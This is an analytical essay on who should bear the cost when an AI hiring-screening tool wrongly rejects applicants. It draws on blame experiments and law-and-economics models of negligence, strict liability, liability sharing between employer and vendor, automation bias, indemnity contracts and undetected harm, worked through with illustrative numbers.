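A crumple zone could form when a person formally approves a decision but has little real control over it. People who hear only that "a recruiter approved the rejection" may picture someone with time to read the application. If the recruiter had 18 seconds, the employer has little reason to disclose this, and the blame may stay with the recruiter.

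In mode B, people may first blame the AI, then the employer if they can't hold the AI responsible. They may also blame the applicant, for instance for not explaining the three-year career break on the CV. The evidence on how harshly they would judge the employer is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people judged an AI's moral violations as more wrong but didn't judge the organisation behind it more harshly. They also cite research in which real jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals.

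How much people blame the vendor seems to depend on whether anyone mentions the vendor. In most of these experiments, participants couldn't blame the vendor, but when Carro and Lagnado described a developer's failings, participants rated the developer as a major cause. So an employer has good reason to tell a jury about tests the vendor skipped, and in mode A the vendor has equally good reason to talk about the recruiter.

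### The limits of invented cases

Most of these findings come from people reading short scenarios online with nothing at stake. Their answers may differ from what they do. Leib and colleagues, for example, found that small differences in perceived responsibility had no effect on punishment. Real jurors also hear witnesses and argue with each other before deciding.

The stories are also much clearer than real disputes. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what each party had done, whereas UnitedHealth and its patients still disagree about whether doctors or software made the decisions. Each story covers only one incident or one team's mistakes. People might judge a recruiter differently if they knew the same tool had wrongly rejected 400 applicants and the recruiter had caught 100 of those errors.

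None of these experiments varied how much time or real authority a human reviewer had, which is the most serious gap for Elish's theory. People might excuse a recruiter if they knew about the 18 seconds, in which case the crumple zone would depend mostly on what the employer discloses. Or they might still blame the recruiter for agreeing to work that way.

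## How should the cost of errors be divided so that fewer occur?

Economists who study liability are more interested in what the employer and the vendor do before a wrong rejection than in who is to blame afterward, because a company that expects to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them. They think liability should lead each party to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

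*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies an idea from Steven Shavell's work on accident law to the companies that supply and use AI. Liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, any that faces no liability will tend to do too little.

### The cheapest combination of precautions

Suppose each of the 400 wrong rejections does £500 of harm to the applicant. The employer can have recruiters review all 8,000 rejections carefully for £3 each (nine minutes at £20 an hour). This catches 60% of the errors, close to the best rate in the experiments on reviewers. The vendor can halve the number of errors by improving the tool, which costs £10,000 per customer.

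| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Wrong rejections left | Harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | 400 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Careful review only | £24,000 | 160 | £80,000 | £104,000 |
| Improved tool only | £10,000 | 200 | £100,000 | £110,000 |
| Both | £34,000 | 80 | £40,000 | £74,000 |

Taking both precautions is cheapest overall, although 80 people still lose their chance unfairly. On this view, preventing those errors too would be worthwhile only if it cost less than £500 per error. The table leaves out correct rejections that recruiters overrule, and counting them would make review less attractive.

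Each precaution makes the other less valuable. Careful review prevents £120,000 of harm with the original tool but only £60,000 with the improved one. Improving the tool prevents £100,000 of harm if nobody reviews its output but only £40,000 if recruiters do.

### Negligence and strict liability as incentives

Suppose for now that only the employer can take care. Under negligence, the employer pays for the harm only if it failed to take a precaution worth taking. If it reviews carefully, it spends £24,000 and owes nothing. If it doesn't, it owes £200,000. Under strict liability, a careful employer spends £24,000 on review and pays £80,000 for the remaining errors, while a careless one still pays £200,000. Both rules lead the employer to review carefully because doing so is cheaper.

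The rules differ in who bears the remaining £80,000. Under negligence the applicants do, so the employer can ignore that cost when deciding whether to use the tool at all. Under strict liability the employer bears it and so has to take it into account. But Buiten and colleagues warn that strict liability can also discourage useful AI, because the company pays for all the harm while other people receive some of the benefits. In hiring, an employer that had to pay for the tool's errors but not for those of unaided recruiters might go back to unaided recruiters even if they made more errors.

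Negligence is also harder for courts to apply. A judge has to decide whether spending £3 per application was reasonable, and if the judge considers an 18-second glance enough, employers will do no more than that. Under strict liability, the judge needs to know only how much harm the tool caused.

Another problem with negligence is that it may be unclear which errors proper care would have prevented. Buiten and colleagues suggest compensating every victim for the share of the risk that proper care would have removed. If 400 applicants were wrongly rejected and proper care by both companies would have reduced that number to 80, then 80% of the errors were avoidable. Each of the 400 would receive £400, which is 80% of a £500 loss, and the payments would add up to the £160,000 of avoidable harm. However, a court may be unable to find out how many applicants were wrongly rejected or how many would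 have been with proper care.

### Which shares make both parties take care?

Suppose the law splits the cost of the harm between the employer and the vendor in fixed proportions. The employer will pay for careful review only if its own share of the harm prevented is at least £24,000. Careful review prevents £120,000 of harm with the original tool, so the employer must bear at least 20% of the harm. With the improved tool, review prevents only £60,000, so the employer must bear at least 40%. The vendor will improve the tool if it bears at least 10% of the harm when nobody reviews, or 25% when recruiters do.

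| Employer's share of the harm | Vendor's share | What they do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Above 60% | The vendor improves the tool, but the employer doesn't review | £110,000 |
| 40–75% | 25–60% | Both take care | £74,000 |
| Above 75% | Below 25% | The employer reviews, but the vendor doesn't improve the tool | £104,000 |

An equal split works partly because of these particular numbers. If careful review cost £5 per application, both precautions would still be worth taking, but the employer would review the improved tool's output only if it bore at least 67% of the harm.

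The example also favors sharing because it treats each precaution as all or nothing. Recruiters can spend anywhere from a few seconds to half an hour on an application. An employer that bears half the harm will pay for an extra minute only if that minute prevents harm worth at least twice its cost. Buiten and colleagues show that when two parties can adjust their level of care gradually, simply dividing the harm between them generally leads both to take too little care.

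Sharing the cost can fail even worse when each precaution is useless without the other. For example, showing which facts lowered each score would help only if the vendor provided the explanations and recruiters read them. If either party doubts the other will do its part, it has no reason to do its own.

Buiten and colleagues illustrate a remedy with an accident that would do €1 million of harm. The accident has a 5% chance of happening if either party is careless and a 3% chance if both are careful, so care by both prevents €20,000 of expected harm. If the parties split the cost of the harm equally, each saves only €10,000 by taking care. If the court instead makes each pay €400,000 when an accident follows a lack of care, each expects to save the full €20,000. The two payments total €800,000, less than the harm. As with the 400 applicants, the court would have to know both probabilities.

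### Why better tools weaken the incentive to check

The employer's decision to review can be written as a condition. If *s* is its share of the harm, *E* the number of errors, *c* the catch rate, *h* the harm per error and *K* the cost of review, it reviews only when

*s* × *c* × *E* × *h* ≥ *K*

As the tool improves, *E* falls but *K* doesn't, because recruiters still have to read 8,000 applications to find the errors. Review becomes less worthwhile, even though each error it catches would have done as much harm as before.

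Some of this decline is desirable. Once the tool makes fewer than 80 errors (1% of its rejections), careful review of every application costs more than the harm it prevents, so even an employer that bore all the harm should stop reviewing. But an employer that bears only half the harm stops at 160 errors, when review would still prevent harm worth twice its cost.

A better tool can therefore leave applicants worse off. Suppose the employer bears half the harm and the vendor's update reduces the tool's errors from 170 to 150. Before the update, the employer reviews carefully and 68 applicants are wrongly rejected. Afterwards, the employer stops reviewing and 150 are wrongly rejected. The total cost rises from £58,000 to £75,000.

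### When buyers can't see how accurate the AI is

So far the employer has known exactly how good the tool is. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes instead that an AI developer can invest in accuracy but its customers cannot see whether it has.

In their model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe option and a risky one that is more rewarding but may seriously harm someone else. The AI recommends one of them. Its recommendation is either reliable, and therefore right, or a hallucination, which is right by chance half the time. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, which sometimes exposes a hallucination. If the risky option goes wrong, the expert also suffers a loss of reputation that nobody compensates. To apply the model to hiring, we have to treat rejection as the risky option, since that is what can harm the applicant.

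If the expert is liable for errors, they check the AI's output the right amount for a given level of accuracy. But the developer then has no reason to improve the AI, because the developer doesn't pay for errors and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest in improving the AI, but the expert usually checks less.

Whether the expert or the developer should be liable depends on how accurate the AI already is. With the values De Chiara and colleagues use in their main illustration, a liable expert checks a favourable recommendation as long as the AI is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. If the developer is liable, the expert never checks. A calculation from the same values shows that expert liability gives the better overall result until the AI is right about 83% of the time, after which developer liability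 is better. The values are invented, so 83% isn't a threshold for real tools. More generally, expert liability is better only if it leads to worthwhile checking, and developer liability is always better once the AI is accurate enough.

In the model, better reviewers can lead to worse AI, because a developer that expects experts to catch 80% of hallucinations has only a fifth as much to gain from each improvement. Making the developer liable can also lead experts who care a lot about their reputation to avoid useful AI, because they know they wouldn't check its output and would still be embarrassed if it was wrong.

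Reputation is probably a weak incentive to avoid errors in hiring, since wrong rejections rarely come to light. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a weak reputational incentive strengthens the case for making the user liable, while an AI that is already very accurate strengthens the case for making the developer liable. The model therefore doesn't clearly show who should be liable when a screening tool is right about 95% of its rejections.

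### When users trust the AI too much

If customers can see how accurate a tool is, they will pay more for a better one, so the vendor profits from improving it even if the customer bears all the harm. De Chiara and colleagues confirm that user liability then works perfectly in their model. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, reach the same conclusion in a different model, as long as users judge the AI's accuracy correctly.

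They then represent automation bias by assuming that users overestimate the AI's accuracy. The AI predicts whether a situation is favourable, and the user makes an effort to learn something the AI doesn't know, such as whether a treatment would help this particular patient. A user who thinks the AI is nearly always right sees little point in the effort.

The bias does the most damage when the AI is very good. If the employer believes that 99% of the tool's rejections are correct when 95% are, it expects 80 errors instead of 400. Careful review then seems only just worth its cost of £24,000, although it would prevent £120,000 of harm. Even full liability can't correct this, because the employer responds to the number of errors it expects.

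Obidzinski and Oytana find that making the vendor bear more of the harm helps only under certain conditions. Moving liability to the vendor directly reduces the user's incentive to make an effort, which is already too weak. It can still help if biased users overvalue improvements so much that the vendor has been spending too much on accuracy. With more liability, the vendor spends less, the AI becomes less accurate and users become more careful. If users undervalue improvements, the vendor already spends too little, and more liability could make it spend more or less.

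A negligence rule is hard to apply in this model because a court would have to set a minimum accuracy for a fast-changing technology and find out how much the vendor had invested. A minimum also can't stop a vendor from spending too much on accuracy to impress its customers.

An employer could reduce the bias more directly by measuring the tool's error rate on a sample of its own applications. If it learned that the rate was 5% instead of 1%, it would have a reason to review the tool's decisions, and no division of liability can provide that reason.

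### How liability changes the choice of mode

An employer can respond to liability by changing who makes the decision. The table shows what the employer would pay under four possible rules if the vendor doesn't improve the tool. Token review again means an 18-second glance, which costs £800 in total and catches eight errors.

| Rule | Full automation | Token review | Careful review | Cheapest for the employer |
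|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer pays for every error | £200,000 | £196,800 | £104,000 | Careful review |
| The vendor pays if no person decided, and otherwise the employer pays | £0 | £196,800 | £104,000 | Full automation |
| The employer pays unless a person approved the rejection | £200,000 | £800 | £24,000 | Token review |
| The employer pays unless a person reviewed the rejection carefully | £200,000 | £196,800 | £24,000 | Careful review |

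Under the second rule, the employer automates because that moves the cost to the vendor. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) describes the same motive among drivers, who may buy a fully autonomous car both to avoid the effort of driving carefully and to shift liability to its manufacturer. This needn't be bad if the car drives better than they do. In hiring, the vendor would have good reason to improve the tool, but the total cost would be £110,000 instead of the £74,000 possible when recruiters also review.

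Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, also hold the manufacturer responsible when a machine is autonomous and the user responsible when a person controls it. In their model, both take the right amount of care under either negligence or strict liability. But users can't choose a mode to avoid liability, because outside conditions, such as a road too icy for an autonomous car, determine which mode is appropriate, and a court can verify them. No such condition forces an employer to use one mode or the other. Even in their model, the manufacturer may sell too many or too few machines and do too much or too little research, and no combination of rules is always best.

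The third and fourth rules differ only in whether a court can tell a careful review from a token one. De Chiara, Manna and Singh analyse a similar rule, under which the developer is liable if the expert checked the AI's output and the expert is liable if she didn't. If the court can verify that she checked but not what she found, and she has little reputation to lose, she may check only to transfer liability, then go ahead even after discovering that the AI's recommendation was a hallucination. A recruiter could likewise open every application, notice the mistakes and click "confirm" anyway. A log of opened files wouldn't reveal this, but planting errors to see whether the recruiter corrects them might.

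Liability also affects how much automation vendors build. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) give an example in which users become less attentive as the AI becomes more autonomous. Each time a person has to step in, it costs them 40, plus any harm their inattention causes.

| AI's autonomy | How often a person must step in | Expected harm each time | Development cost | Total social cost | Vendor's profit if users pay for harm | Vendor's profit if it pays for harm |
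|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 | 7 | 1 |

High autonomy is best for society because people rarely step in, even though they do more harm each time they do. The vendor builds a highly autonomous AI only if it has to pay for the harm. But it can then earn 2 instead of 1 by charging a higher price that only 75% of customers will accept. These customers understand that their own inattention causes harm, so they value not being liable. The other 25% go without the AI, which is worse for society.

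That result depends on the assumption that more autonomy reduces total harm. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua consider semi-autonomous products such as self-driving cars, which may have too much autonomy. They find that making AI liable for more than the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and benefit society, even if companies do less research. A regulator would therefore need to know whether a tool decides better than the people it replaces before using liability to encourage or discourage automation.

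### The recruiter has different incentives from the employer

An employer that wants careful review still has to get recruiters to do it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task themselves, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. The employee considers their own effort and what they personally stand to gain or lose, but the employer usually has more at stake.

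In the paper's main numerical example, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the employee at 75%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the employer. Using the AI without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so on average the employee loses 1.4 units and the employer 2.6. The employee therefore prefers unchecked AI whenever doing the task would take more than 1.4 units of effort. In every such case the employer is worse off, even after counting what it saves on the employee's effort.

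The employee in the model knows exactly how often the AI fails, so automation bias is not involved. The model also predicts that an employee who becomes slightly better at checking, or whose AI improves slightly, can suddenly switch from doing every task personally to delegating all of them. An employer that watches for gradual changes in how its staff work might see no warning.

An employer that bears all the harm from wrong rejections may still get token reviews from its recruiters if it rewards them only for speed. It can encourage careful review by rewarding them for catching planted errors, but it also has to give them time to check. Making recruiters pay for errors would be a poor substitute, because they can't improve the tool or choose how many applications they receive.

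### When a contract undoes the legal division

The law determines who initially bears the cost of an error, but the employer and the vendor can agree to share it differently. If they bargain well, the legal division may hardly affect how much care they take. Suppose the employer is fully liable and reviews the tool's output carefully. If improving the tool would save the employer £40,000 and cost the vendor £10,000, both gain if the employer pays the vendor any amount between those figures to improve it.

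That bargain requires the employer to know whether the vendor has improved the tool. Otherwise, the vendor can take the money and do nothing. An indemnity for part of the harm may solve this. If the vendor covers 40% of the harm, it will pay £32,000 if it leaves the tool alone, but £26,000, including the cost of the work, if it improves the tool. The employer still bears 60%, so it will keep reviewing. Compared with bearing all the harm from an unimproved tool, the employer saves £56,000, so it should be willing to pay a higher price for the tool that more than covers the vendor's £26,000.

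Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over what its AI produces. The promise makes Microsoft bear the cost of infringement, which gives customers some reason to believe that the company is trying to prevent it. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why Microsoft made the promise.

If the vendor indemnified the employer for every error, the employer would have no financial reason to review the AI's output. Shifting liability to the vendor gives the vendor more reason to prevent errors and the employer less. Buiten and colleagues conclude that contracts can't fully solve this problem when preventing errors requires care from both parties and neither can prove that it took care.

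Contracts can also undo a good legal division. Suppose the law splits the cost of the harm equally, which leads both parties to take care, but the vendor's standard terms require the employer to indemnify it. The employer then bears the whole cost, the vendor leaves the tool as it is, and the total cost rises from £74,000 to £104,000. A large, well-informed employer could demand a lower price or refuse the term, but a small one usually can't. The applicants, who have the most to lose, take no part in the negotiation.

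Lawmakers can prevent this by making part of the vendor's liability impossible to transfer, as product liability law often does. This protects employers that can't bargain, but it could also block useful agreements between large companies that understand the risks. A rule that applied only to standard terms would block fewer of those agreements.

### When the employer can't pay

The deterrent effect of liability is limited by how much a company has to lose. Suppose a small employer has £20,000 and would close if it owed more. Without review, it would cause £200,000 of harm but lose only its £20,000, which is less than the £24,000 that careful review costs. It has no financial reason to review, and most of its victims get nothing.

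One answer is to make the vendor pay whatever the employer can't. Hay and Spier proposed this for ordinary products in 2005. De Chiara and colleagues cite it as a reason to involve the manufacturer even where user liability would otherwise work best, as do Obidzinski and Oytana. The vendor would face £180,000 of liability for this employer's errors, so it would improve the tool. It might also refuse to sell to employers that have no insurance or don't review the tool's output, which would give companies that can't pay damages some reason to be careful. The drawback is that small employers might have to pay more for the tool or go without it.

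Compulsory insurance would guarantee that applicants receive compensation, but Buiten and colleagues warn that it can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. An employer that pays the same premium whether or not it reviews will skip the review to save the £24,000. Insurers could charge less to employers that test the tool and measure their reviewers' catch rates, if they had enough data to know what those precautions were worth.

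The vendor may not be able to pay, especially if it is a start-up facing claims from many employers' applicants at once. The employers would then be a more reliable source of compensation.

### When nobody notices the harm

Wrongly rejected applicants usually don't know that an error occurred. If only one in ten receives compensation, a fully liable employer pays for 10% of the harm and behaves as if the law had assigned it a 10% share. That is below the 20% share at which careful review becomes worthwhile for the employer.

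With the original tool, the employer will review only if at least a fifth of the harm is compensated. For both parties to take care, the employer has to pay for 40% of the harm and the vendor for 25%, so no division of compensation will get both precautions unless at least 65% of the harm is compensated. The actual share is probably far lower. In the lawsuit over nH Predict, even patients who knew that their insurer had stopped paying appealed only about 0.2% of the time.

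*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents in general. Companies check too little whenever they bear only part of the harm, and they stop checking altogether as that part approaches zero. According to the paper, typical reasons they don't bear all of it are weak enforcement and harm that is delayed or spread thinly over many people.

When little of the harm comes to light, there is a case for concentrating liability on the party with the cheapest precaution. If applicants obtain compensation for 15% of the harm, making the employer pay all of that compensation won't lead it to review decisions, because review is worthwhile only if the employer bears at least 20% of the harm. Making the vendor pay instead would lead it to improve the tool, which is worthwhile once the vendor bears 10%.

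Courts could also increase the compensation. If one in ten victims wins a claim, awarding each winner £5,000 instead of £500 makes the employer pay for the full harm. But nobody knows the true proportion, and an employer whose errors were easy to notice would pay far too much. Victims who never learn about the error would still get nothing.

Companies can also influence how easily harm is traced to their AI. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, points out that a poor but opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. Chan (2026) argues in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* that when AI acts as a doctor, the best liability rule depends on whether the medical record can separate the AI's errors from the natural course of the illness and from patients' failure to follow advice.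 Chan adds that developers can design the record as well as the AI, so they may design it to protect themselves.

A vendor that would be liable for errors visible in its logs has a reason to keep fewer logs. Lawmakers can counter this by requiring records and presuming that a company without them was at fault. They can also require employers to test a sample of rejections and report the error rate to a regulator, which could fine employers that skipped the test even if no applicant complained. Carefully reviewing 500 of the 8,000 rejections at £3 each would cost £1,500. If 5% were wrong, the recruiters would find about 15 of the 25 errors in the sample, and the employer could see from this that careful review of the rest was worth paying for.
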